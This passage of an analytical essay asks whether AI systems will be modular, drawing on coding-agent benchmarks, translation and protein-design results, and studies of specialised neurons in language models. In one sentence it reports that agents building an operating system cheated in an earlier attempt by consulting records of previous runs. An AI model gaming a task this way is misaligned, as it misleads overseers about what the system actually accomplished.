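where CC is one plus the number of branch points in the function and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%. If an agent adds a feature by putting 10 more branches and 44 more lines into the large function, erosion rises to 64%. If it writes three more small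 functions instead, erosion falls to 43%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages by adding almost identical branches for each new option. The share of programs that passed a stage's basic tests fell from 65% at the start to 36% at the end, and the cost per stage more than doubled. The best agent passed all the tests, old and new, at only 14.8% of the stages.

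Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 public Python projects. Average erosion was 0.34 in these projects, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects. Lehman's law seems to hold for both, but more strongly for the agents' code. The difference in how fast they erode is harder to judge, because a new stage in the benchmark and a new version of an established project may involve very different amounts of work.

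The benchmark gives less support to the idea that bad structure caused the failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. But the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Perhaps the programs were too small for structure to matter much, or the instruction took attention away from getting the details right. Starting with cleaner code also did not generally stop the code from decaying later.

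Other tests suggest that agents were better at tidying details than at organising a program. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, asked five models to improve the same code ten times in a row. Nearly all the gains came in the first round, but the models usually kept editing, and the classes, the main building blocks of these programs, grew more and more dependent on one another. In Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' *Needle in the Repo* (2026), coding systems made maintainable changes in 36.2% of cases on average. They succeeded in only 15.2% of the cases that required dividing responsibilities sensibly, and in 4.3% of those that required controlling which parts depend on which.

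Less evidence comes from ordinary use. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traced 302,600 AI-written changes through 6,299 public projects, but left the study of architectural faults for later work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that the structure of new code differed significantly among five agents and human programmers, with no agent best on every measure. Conclusions about "AI code" in general may therefore depend on which agents a researcher tested.

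### Whether newer models do better

Some of these weaknesses are already shrinking. Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's funders, has a results page, *SlopCode Bench*, that includes models released after the original paper. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra passes every test at 16.3% of the stages, only slightly more than GPT-5.5 did. About 16% of its lines are duplicated or needlessly wordy, compared with 32% for GPT-5.5 and 19% in the human projects. But its erosion score is 0.56, no better than GPT-5.5's and still well above the human average.

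One model has matched senior engineers on a task that was mostly about architecture. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) asked models to redesign the live collaboration system of Proof, a document editor that kept crashing. Two senior engineers who did the same job scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. The benchmark covers a single program, but the rapid improvement makes it risky to treat the failures of early 2026 as permanent.

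Newer models also divide their programs more without being told to. Lyu and colleagues let single agents spend many hours rebuilding three programs: a compiler, a tool for compressing web-page styles and a viewer for comparing files. The table gives the median for the three.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | Original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 4,193 | 8,341 | 27,030 |
| Files | 1 | 21 | 99 |
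| Average CC per function | 25.6 | 17.6 | 4.5 |
| Hidden tests passed | 75% | 92% | 100% |

The older model typically put everything in one file and still passed three-quarters of the tests. This supports the sceptics of modularity, since few human programmers would willingly work in a single file of several thousand lines. But the newer model, which got further, also used more structure, as Hanson would expect. The comparison doesn't show that the structure caused the improvement, because the newer model was better in other ways and had learned from code that people had divided into files.

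Groups of agents wrote more modular programs than single agents did, much as MacCormack and his colleagues found with people. This was partly because the researchers had asked for a separate module for each agent. On the file viewer, where the single agent kept nearly all its code in one file, the group also did clearly better for the same money. On the compiler, a group of agents using the older model did worse than a single agent using it. In another trial, nine agents each wrote one library for a programming language. The libraries for two features needed a connection to the core of the program that no agent had built. That missing connection accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the single agent passed and the group failed.

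### An operating system, a company's code and a proof

Google (2026) reported in May that 93 agents had built a working operating system from a single prompt, with its own memory management, file system and drivers, for $916.92. The system could run a version of the game Doom. Google acknowledged that the code was below the standard of experienced developers and lacked many features of a modern operating system. In an earlier attempt, the agents had cheated by consulting the records of previous runs.

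In *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) objected that the phrase "single prompt" was misleading, because the instructions behind the system ran to many thousands of lines. Google had not defined what counted as human help, or checked how much the agents had copied, although small operating systems are common student projects with many examples online. Google had not published the code or the full instructions, so outsiders could not examine them. Rabanser and colleagues still took the experiment as further evidence that groups of agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

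The missing code matters most for Hanson's premise, because without it nobody can measure how strongly the system's parts depend on one another. The parts that Google listed are the standard textbook divisions of an operating system, so the agents showed that they could fill in a structure that people had worked out over decades. It remains unknown whether they could have found a good structure for a new kind of program, or managed without one. Google also did not report what happened when someone later tried to change the system.

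Anthropic's own use of AI covers a much longer period of real work. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures rule out the idea that AI can only write small, separate programs. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work, however, so the figures do not show who decides where the boundaries between parts of the code go. The volume of code also does not measure its quality, because an agent that copies the same logic into ten places writes more code than one that puts it in a single function.

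The strongest counterexample to the idea that the limit lies in size itself is a mathematical proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days, but the Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release.

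An AI can therefore get every step right in something far too long for anyone to read, provided that a machine can check it. Such a long proof can still have structure. Lean proofs usually build on many smaller results, and once Lean has checked one of these, later steps can rely on its statement and ignore its proof. The statement is an interface in Parnas's sense, and a stricter one than most software has. A proof also resembles the programs that Lehman excluded from his law, because its specification never changes. Operating systems and payroll programs have no complete specification for a machine to check them against, and their users keep asking for new features.

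On 25 November a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, less than half of one per cent as long as the 17-million-line original. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with independent computer checks. Most of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, although the line counts do not show whether the saving came from dividing the proof into smaller results more effectively or from shortening the arguments within them. Mathematicians who want to understand or extend the proof have good reason to prefer the shorter version, but Lean accepted both.

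## Learning in place of design: the case that AI breaks the pattern

The programs that Brooks and Parnas studied, like the code that AI agents produce, consist of instructions that somebody chose to write. A training procedure finds the weights of a neural network without anyone choosing them. If training keeps producing better systems than design does, the troubles of OS/360 may be a poor guide to advanced AI. This is the main reason to doubt Hanson's third premise, that AI resembles firms and software closely enough for the same pattern to apply.

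### Shah's argument

Rohin Shah based his objection to Drexler's report on end-to-end learning, which means training one network to turn raw input into final output instead of designing a chain of separate stages. Shah wrote that by 2019 it had already beaten such structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be winning in robotics. He agreed with Drexler that collections of services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to do most tasks better than the services as soon as anyone could build one.

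Two years later Shah put this more carefully. For any particular task, end-to-end learning beats a structured approach once it has enough data, network size and computing power, at least on inputs like those it trained on. With less, the structured approach usually does better. Harder tasks need more of all three. As resources grow, single networks therefore take over one task after another, while people build structured systems for new, harder tasks. He expected this to continue until AI was a little beyond human level, and made no prediction after that.

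### Why joint training can win

A hotel's automatic booking line might use a speech recogniser to turn each call into text and a separate program to read the text and reserve a room. If a caller on a bad connection asks to stay for fourteen nights, the recogniser might, from the sound alone, give "forty" a probability of 55% and "fourteen" 45%. It would then pass "forty" to the booking program.

The hotel's records show that guests book fourteen nights nine times as often as forty. Combining this with the recogniser's probabilities gives odds of 0.45 × 9 to 0.55 × 1, which makes "fourteen" 88% likely. The booking program has the records but can't do this calculation, because the interface passes on only the recogniser's best guess.

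An engineer who noticed the problem could redesign the interface to carry both probabilities. But somebody would have to notice every such case, including the hesitation in a caller's voice that suggests they are about to change their mind. When developers train both stages as one network, the early layers can pass on anything, and training strengthens whatever helps get the final booking right.

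Joint training also changes which mistakes the early stages make. Suppose that in a thousand calls one recogniser mishears 90 greetings and 10 dates, while another mishears 120 greetings and no dates. Engineers who train and test the recogniser separately will choose the first because it makes fewer mistakes, but the hotel would be better off with the second. If training adjusts the whole network to reduce errors in the final bookings, the early layers become more accurate on dates than on greetings.

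A further advantage comes from sharing skills between tasks. One participant in the discussion of Shah's comments imagined a single language model that supported a phone keyboard's autocorrect, several text classifiers and a translation service. Each could send its errors back to the shared model, which would then improve for all of them. The participant thought Drexler's model allowed for this, so there might be a spectrum between fully separate services and one network. Shah broadly agreed, but worried that what passed between the services would become harder for people to read the longer developers trained them together. The main safety advantage of Drexler's model depends on people being able to read these exchanges.

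Drexler raised a different objection in emails to Shah. He argued that end-to-end training works when a task has one kind of input and one kind of output, but a general intelligence has to connect many kinds of input to many kinds of output. He expected few direct links between skills as different as organic chemistry, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, in any kind of mind. If so, merging them into one network would gain little. Shah suspected that these subjects seem separate only because human minds are limited, but admitted that he didn't know how to argue for this. He also accepted that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

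### Google's change of translation system

Translation is the clearest historical case, because Google tested the old and new methods side by side. Google Translate was originally phrase-based. It split a sentence into short runs of words, used statistics on existing translations to find likely translations for each, and used other components to arrange the pieces and judge how natural the result sounded. In 2016 Google began to replace this system with a single neural network, described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016).

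Researchers had first added neural networks to phrase-based translation systems as components, which improved the systems but didn't fix their basic weaknesses. Translating with a neural network alone had usually been less accurate than using a phrase-based system, especially one built from very large collections of text. These networks were also slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left out part of a sentence.

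In Google's network, an encoder turned the original sentence into lists of numbers, a decoder produced the translation piece by piece, and an attention mechanism determined which parts of the original mattered most for the next piece. Training adjusted all three together. Google also had far more training data than most researchers, with collections a hundred to a thousand times larger than the public ones. The public collection for English and French contained 36 million pairs of sentences.

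People fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences in each direction, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation. The table gives the average scores.

| Direction | Human translator | Neural | Phrase-based | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 | 87% |
| Spanish to English | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 | 63% |
| English to French | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 | 64% |
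| French to English | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 | 83% |
| English to Chinese | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 | 58% |
| Chinese to English | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 | 60% |

Google described this as a 60% reduction in translation errors, but the figure is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. For English to French, the gap was 0.564 points and the new system closed 0.363 points of it, or 64%. Measured against a perfect score of 6, the shortfall fell from 1.068 to 0.705, a reduction of 34%. Across the six translation directions, this stricter measure gives reductions of between 25% and 49%. That is still a very large gain from one change of method, although the test used isolated and fairly simple sentences.

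People still designed parts of the system. Wu and colleagues broke rare words into fragments, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud". They also added two hand-made rules for choosing between possible translations. One corrected a bias related to length, and the other penalised leaving words out. In one test, these rules raised the network's BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4. BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches one by a person.

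The next result supports Shah. The researchers trained the network further, rewarding it for the quality of whole sentences. Afterwards, the same two hand-designed rules added at most 0.2 points, apparently because the network had already learned to cover the entire sentence.

But the further training raised the BLEU score of a group of eight networks from 40.35 to 41.16 without improving the average score from human judges, which went from 4.46 to 4.44. End-to-end learning improves whatever its developers measure, which may not be what they want. Google left the further training out of the tests on its own data. Wu and colleagues also still called details such as the two rules essential.

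This history is good evidence against designing the inside of a translation system by hand, but much weaker evidence against dividing AI into services. Google replaced a chain of components with a single network that still only translated. Translation was Drexler's favourite example of a service, and he accepted that the inside of a service might remain a black box.

### The bitter lesson

A month after Hanson's post, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the same thing had happened throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying to them. Later the approach stops improving, and eventually a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes it.

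His examples came from several fields. The computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers gave up their hand-designed methods for detecting edges and shapes.

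Sutton's explanation was that computing power gets exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. Suppose built-in knowledge lets a hand-built system perform as well as a general method that uses ten times as much computing power. If the price of computing halves every two years, the general method will catch up at equal cost after about 6.6 years, provided the hand-built system can't make good use of the extra power. A company that needs a product next year should still choose the hand-built system.

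Sutton's lesson is about knowledge that people build in, which isn't quite the same as structure. He noted that modern vision networks keep convolution, a design people chose, in which a network applies the same small filter across a whole picture. The successful Go programs had a search procedure and a learned way of judging positions. Sutton wanted researchers to build in only general methods for discovering complexity. His argument is a reason to doubt boundaries that people draw in advance, but it leaves open whether training produces boundaries of its own.

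All of Sutton's examples also have a clear measure of success. A program can play millions of games of Go and get the result of each one immediately. A company choosing which medicine to develop may wait ten years for a result and get only a few in its history. The bitter lesson may eventually hold for such decisions too, but Sutton's examples are not evidence that it will.

### One large cost in place of many

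Neither Google's experience nor Sutton's lesson explains why a single model should do many unrelated tasks. Matthew Barnett supplied an argument for this in 2023. Drexler's report had given him the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, and that automation would spread gradually from there. Barnett acknowledged that Drexler might not have meant this.

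Training a separate model from scratch for each task made some sense in 2018, when most training budgets were tiny. Barnett thought it absurdly wasteful for models that need around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. A developer can instead train one foundation model and adapt it cheaply to each task.

In his example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. The alternative is to spend $999 billion once on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. Automating *n* tasks then costs *n* trillion dollars from scratch, or $999 billion plus *n* billion with the general model.

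| Number of tasks | Separate models | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

For a single task, the two methods cost the same. For 100 tasks, separate models cost about 91 times as much.

The general model also changes how quickly automation happens. Suppose automating each task is worth $50 billion. With separate models, nobody would automate any of them, since each would cost 20 times what it was worth. With a general model, automating 20 tasks would be worth $1 trillion and cost $1.019 trillion. A developer who expected to automate only 20 tasks would therefore not begin. At 21 tasks the project would make a profit, and every task after that would cost $1 billion and bring in $50 billion. The economy would go from no automation to nearly complete automation in one step.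 Barnett called this "one big innovation 'lump'", the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

The size of the lump depends heavily on how much of the cost can be shared across tasks. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, one task would again cost $1 trillion. But ten tasks would cost $5.5 trillion and a hundred would cost $50.5 trillion, so sharing would never save more than half. Each further task would also have to be worth $500 billion to justify the adaptation. Hanson's expectation of gradual change is therefore more plausible if fitting a model to a particular job is expensive, for example because it requires collecting private records or proving to a regulator that the model is safe.

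Barnett's example also assumes that a developer gets all the generality at once. He recognised that it had come in stages, with GPT-3 more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 more general than GPT-3. He guessed that a model able to automate almost everything people do would need 100,000 to 10 billion times as much training computation as one able to automate a few valuable tasks. If training runs grew fourfold every year, that increase would take roughly 8 to 17 years. That would be fast for a change affecting the whole economy, but developers could sell models at many smaller steps along the way.

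Even with these qualifications, Barnett found a strong source of task lumpiness that Hanson's comparison with firms left out, the sharing of one expensive training run among many tasks. This sharing doesn't imply a single agent, but the many AIs Barnett expected would be built from a few base models, and a fault in one of those could reappear in products across the economy.

### General and specialised models in 2026

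If Barnett is right, general models should increasingly match models built for one subject. Protein science is a demanding test because researchers have already trained successful specialised models on large databases of known proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can attach to. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body.

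On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design new proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. A Japanese account of the results, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists the models' scores on several computer-based tests alongside those of specialised models.

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
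|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a chosen overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The first score came from an internal research model that OpenAI has not released. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI tested before its release, scored slightly below RFdiffusion on designing three-dimensional shapes. The models were also weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its amino acid sequence. OpenAI warned that the models might have memorised some of the test material.

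Laboratory results were more mixed. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. More than half of these successes were for one target, and another target had only one. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), noted that the original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%. At these rates, a laboratory would test about nine of GPT-6.2's designs to find one that works, compared with about five from RFdiffusion.

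GPT-6.2 did better when it kept an existing shape and rewrote part of the sequence. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions attached to the target.

Newer specialised models may be further ahead. Biohub, a research organisation that develops AI for biology, reported success rates of 36% to 88% for small binding proteins that it designed with its ESMFold2 model. These figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because only one of Biohub's five targets was also among OpenAI's and some proteins are much easier to bind than others.

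General models also predict the effects of changes to a protein quite well, though not as well as the best specialised models. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 13 general models ranked altered proteins in 276 tasks, without tools or information about structure. The best one beat most specialised models that also worked from sequences alone, but not the leading specialist. Specialised models are also still improving. In *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026), the VenusREM2 model raised the record on ProteinGym, the main benchmark of this kind, by 0.038 to 0.556, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

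The same November paper recounts an earlier finding that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 can predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins about as well as dedicated protein models. The researchers who found this saw little or no such ability in the models they tested from other companies. The difference could come from how many protein sequences each company put in its training data. If so, the Claude models learned the subject directly, and the finding doesn't show that skills learned from ordinary text carry over to biology.

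General models can also direct specialised ones. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, wrote a protein designer's working knowledge into a long set of instructions and had Claude run the project. Claude ran RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN and several other specialised models, which used 12,500 hours on high-end chips. It produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with success rates of roughly 22% to 35%. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argued that Claude had learned no new protein physics, and that it contributed by letting people without expertise use the specialists' tools.

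The targets differed again, so nobody can say how much the specialised models added to Claude's success. But the combination worked well, as Drexler would have expected. Neither the network nor the assembly was unified, although one general model planned the work.

The specialised protein models are also neural networks that learned from data, so their success doesn't support a return to design by hand. The evidence from proteins therefore supports Sutton on learning but only partly confirms Barnett's claim. General models have caught up with some specialised ones surprisingly quickly, but they haven't yet made the best ones unnecessary.

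### Cheap models for routine work

Barnett himself gave a reason why specialised models would survive. A general model has to be large, which makes it cost more to run. Once developers have adapted a general model to a task, they can save money by compressing it until it does that task acceptably and little else. He thought an AI chief executive would need to be as general as possible, but an AI translator could manage with much less computing power.

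Suppose a general model costs 1 cent per answer, and a company could spend $100,000 on a small specialised model that costs 0.05 cents per answer. The company would save 0.95 cents per answer and recover its investment after about 10.5 million answers. A bank that sorts a million messages a day would reach that in under two weeks, while a law firm with a thousand questions a day would need almost 29 years. Specialised models therefore make the most sense for routine, high-volume work. Falling prices weaken the case for specialising, because if both models cost half as much to run, the company would need twice as many answers to recover the same $100,000.

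Developers also meet some of this demand with smaller general models. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol was the most capable, Terra cost less, and Luna was the fastest and cheapest. A customer who wants cheap answers can buy a smaller general model instead of paying to create a specialised one.

OpenAI has also adapted models to particular subjects, with uneven benefits. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, the company's biology model beat the general GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in a benchmark of biology literature review and laboratory planning, but not on the other five.

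### Whether integration has a direction

Hanson anticipated much of this argument in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, where he remarked that integration had often risen and fallen in particular kinds of system. In the 1960s, for example, IBM made most of the hardware and software for its computers. By the 1990s a typical personal computer had an Intel processor, a Microsoft operating system and parts from dozens of other suppliers. Apple has since gone back to designing its own processors. Someone who extrapolated from any one of these periods would have been wrong about the next.

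The changes in AI are harder to dismiss as ordinary ups and downs. Vision, speech, translation and games all moved from hand-designed systems to learned ones, and Sutton identified cheaper computing as a common cause. As long as computing keeps getting cheaper, a return to hand-designed translation systems seems very unlikely. Hanson's reply is stronger for tasks where cheaper computing helps less, such as those with little data or no quick way to measure success.

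His forecast was also about systems "of vastly larger ability and scope" than those of 2019, and the later version of Shah's argument is compatible with it. If end-to-end learning needs more resources for harder tasks, the most ambitious systems at any given time will tend to have several parts, even as single networks take over all the tasks that were difficult ten years earlier. The protein projects fit this description. A general model can now do work that recently required a specialised one, but researchers who want the best results still combine it with several others.

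## Structure inside trained networks

The general model that planned the protein projects was one component of a larger system, but it may have components of its own. Hanson's fourth premise was that the lack of visible structure in machine learning is weak evidence about systems of far greater ability and scope. One reason could be that the structure exists but people cannot see it. Nobody divides a neural network into working parts by hand, but training could still produce groups of neurons (the network's units) that work largely on their own. Researchers can now find such groups and disable them to see which abilities disappear.

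### A measure of modularity

The physicists Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, devised the standard score for a division of a network into groups. Their score, Q, compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share that would fall there by chance:

Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

The sum runs over all groups *i*, where eᵢᵢ is the fraction of all links that have both ends in group *i*, and aᵢ is the fraction of all link ends that are in group *i*. The formula subtracts aᵢ² because that is the probability that both ends of a link would land in group *i* if links joined nodes at random.

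Suppose six nodes form two triangles, ABC and DEF, and a seventh link joins C to D. Three of the seven links lie inside ABC, so its eᵢᵢ is 3/7. The seven links have 14 ends, and seven of those are at A, B or C, so its aᵢ is 1/2. The other triangle has the same values, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. The table compares this with two worse divisions of the same network.

| Groups | Links inside groups | Expected by chance | Q |
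|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| ABD and CEF | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| All six nodes together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Newman and Girvan found that networks with clear groups usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. The triangles score near the bottom of that range even though their groups are obvious, partly because the best possible score tends to rise with network size. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) points out that random networks can also score very high, so a value of Q means little without a comparison to the values for random networks of the same size.

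Q is also awkward to apply to neural networks. In most of them, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so researchers have to account for the strength of each connection. Q also describes only how neurons are connected, and two groups with few connections between them might still both be necessary for every task.

### How parts can form without a designer

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested one possible cause of modularity by evolving small networks on a computer. Each network received eight inputs, like an eight-pixel retina, and had to detect whether certain patterns were present on both the left and right halves. The program started with random networks and, for 25,000 generations, copied the better ones with random changes. In 50 trials it selected networks for accuracy alone. In another 50 it also selected against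 long connections, but applied this second criterion only a quarter of the time.

Q was typically 0.18 without the cost and 0.42 with it. In 56% of the trials with the cost, the best division of the network put the left inputs in one group and the right inputs in the other, which never happened without the cost. The cost also improved the median network's accuracy from 98% to 100%.

Clune and colleagues then changed the task so that a pattern on either side was enough. Networks that had evolved with a penalty on connections typically adapted in three generations, while the others took 65. A network with separate detectors for left and right can keep both and change only the step that combines them. Parnas recommended modules to programmers for much the same reason, but here the modules arose because connections were penalized. Many tangled networks also solved the original task perfectly,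 so selection for accuracy alone did not favor modular networks over them.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon had found a different cause of modularity in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005). They evolved logic circuits towards changing goals that each combined the same smaller problems in a different way. For example, a circuit might first have to detect whether X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W, and later whether at least one pair differs. The circuits evolved a module for each smaller problem, which they usually did not do under a constant goal. As *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* recounts, even a network that began with modules soon lost them under a constant goal, because extra connections between the modules improved its performance. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough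 to solve mathematically, in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009). Clune and colleagues got the most modular networks by combining changing goals with connection costs.

Language models face a weak version of the first pressure, since developers usually penalise large weights slightly during training. The second may matter more. One passage of text requires grammar and arithmetic, and the next requires grammar and an understanding of people's motives, so training keeps recombining the same skills. But these experiments evolved tiny networks, and developers train language models by a different method, so researchers would have to examine language models directly to find out whether the same thing happens in them.

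### Early searches

Researchers first looked for modules in networks trained on small tasks. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues grouped neurons by the strength of their connections. Trained networks usually divided into groups more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights randomly shuffled.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Róbert Csordás and colleagues looked for modules by function rather than by wiring, identifying the weights a network needed for each part of a task. They found that different operations often used different weights. But when a network had to do the same operation on two different sets of inputs, it tended to learn it twice, in separate weights. The networks developed specialised parts but tended not to reuse them, whereas a programmer would write such an operation once and call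 it whenever it was needed.

### Specialised neurons in language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence that language models have parts. The study covered six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

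For every task, the researchers wrote pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two versions by the effect of a small change in its activity on the model's answer. If a neuron's activity is 3 on one version and 1 on the other, and each extra unit favours the right answer by 0.2, it scores 0.4. A neuron that is equally active on both versions scores zero, even if the model could not work without it.

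Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Language neurons were the most specialised. Disrupting them reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks outside language. Social reasoning neurons were less specialised, with reductions of 7.9% on other social reasoning tasks and 2.0% on tasks in other domains.

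GPT-2, an older and much weaker model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. This fits Hanson's expectation that more capable systems need more structure, although one weak model is little evidence of a trend. Han and colleagues suggested that separation prevents skills from interfering with each other. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to combine logic with reasoning about motives and the path of a bullet. If these skills shared neurons, training that improved one could damage another.

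The separation between domains is only partial, since their 3.0% overlap is far above chance. Two random selections of 0.1% of neurons would share about 0.1% of their members or fewer. Low overlap is also not the same as the weak interaction that Simon required of nearly independent parts, because two groups can have no neurons in common and still exchange information constantly. The reasoning neurons, for example, presumably depend on the language neurons to interpret the question.

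Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, found that whether neurons appear specialized depends heavily on which domains are compared. They measured how active each of 939,008 neurons was on different kinds of text, in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. If a neuron's average activity is 7 on code and 1 each on English, Spanish and Chinese, code has a 70% share of its activity. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons in each model had a share above 60% for one language or for code. When the researchers compared academic areas, such as biomedicine and the humanities, no neuron had a share above 60% for any one area.

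Armstrong and colleagues then silenced the 2% of neurons most specialised in each kind of text. With its Chinese neurons silenced, Mistral's model gave the correct next token in Chinese text about 5,300 times less probability, on average, than with the same number of random neurons silenced. Its predictions in English changed by about 1%. But silencing the code neurons also reduced scores on mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points compared with silencing random neurons. Someone who removed the code neurons, thinking they were only a programming module, would have unexpectedly damaged the model's mathematical ability too.

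The lack of neurons specific to individual academic subjects is relevant to Drexler's disagreement with Shah about how separate those subjects are. At least in small models, even very different subjects seem to use much the same neurons. However, a simple statistical test could identify the subject from the overall pattern of activity more than 85% of the time, so the network does represent the difference between subjects.

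### Parts that are not groups of neurons

A network can separate two functions even when every neuron contributes to both. Suppose neuron 1 has activity *g* + *m* and neuron 2 has activity *g* − *m*, where *g* carries information about grammar and *m* about meaning. Silencing either neuron harms both functions. But the average of the two activities is *g*, and half their difference is *m*, so a researcher who replaces both activities with their average removes the meaning and leaves the grammar intact.

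Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for modules made of combinations of neurons. They trained small networks on 11 tasks, damaged each part of a network, and scored how selectively this harmed one of two unrelated tasks. Earlier researchers had concluded that one type of network had no modules. Its score was zero when the parts were groups of neurons, but 0.47 when they were combinations of neurons.

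In language models, Saha and colleagues also found one set of combinations for grammar and another for meaning. Sentences with similar values in the first set tended to share a grammatical pattern, and those with similar values in the second tended to be paraphrases. This shows that a network represents grammar and meaning separately, which is weaker evidence than showing that it can lose one and keep the other.

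Researchers are more likely to find parts in a network when they have more freedom to define what counts as a part. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the neurons of a small model into 10, 15 or 20 modules. Sorting into 10 produced one module for writing, while sorting into 20 produced separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing. All these groups make sense to people, but the researchers chose how many to look for, and nothing in the network shows that 10 or 20 is the right number.

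### Tracing individual computations

Other researchers follow a single computation from input to output, as Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model's neurons were hard to interpret, so they trained a substitute for parts of the network, with components that were each active for a narrower idea than a neuron was. They then traced how these components influenced one another.

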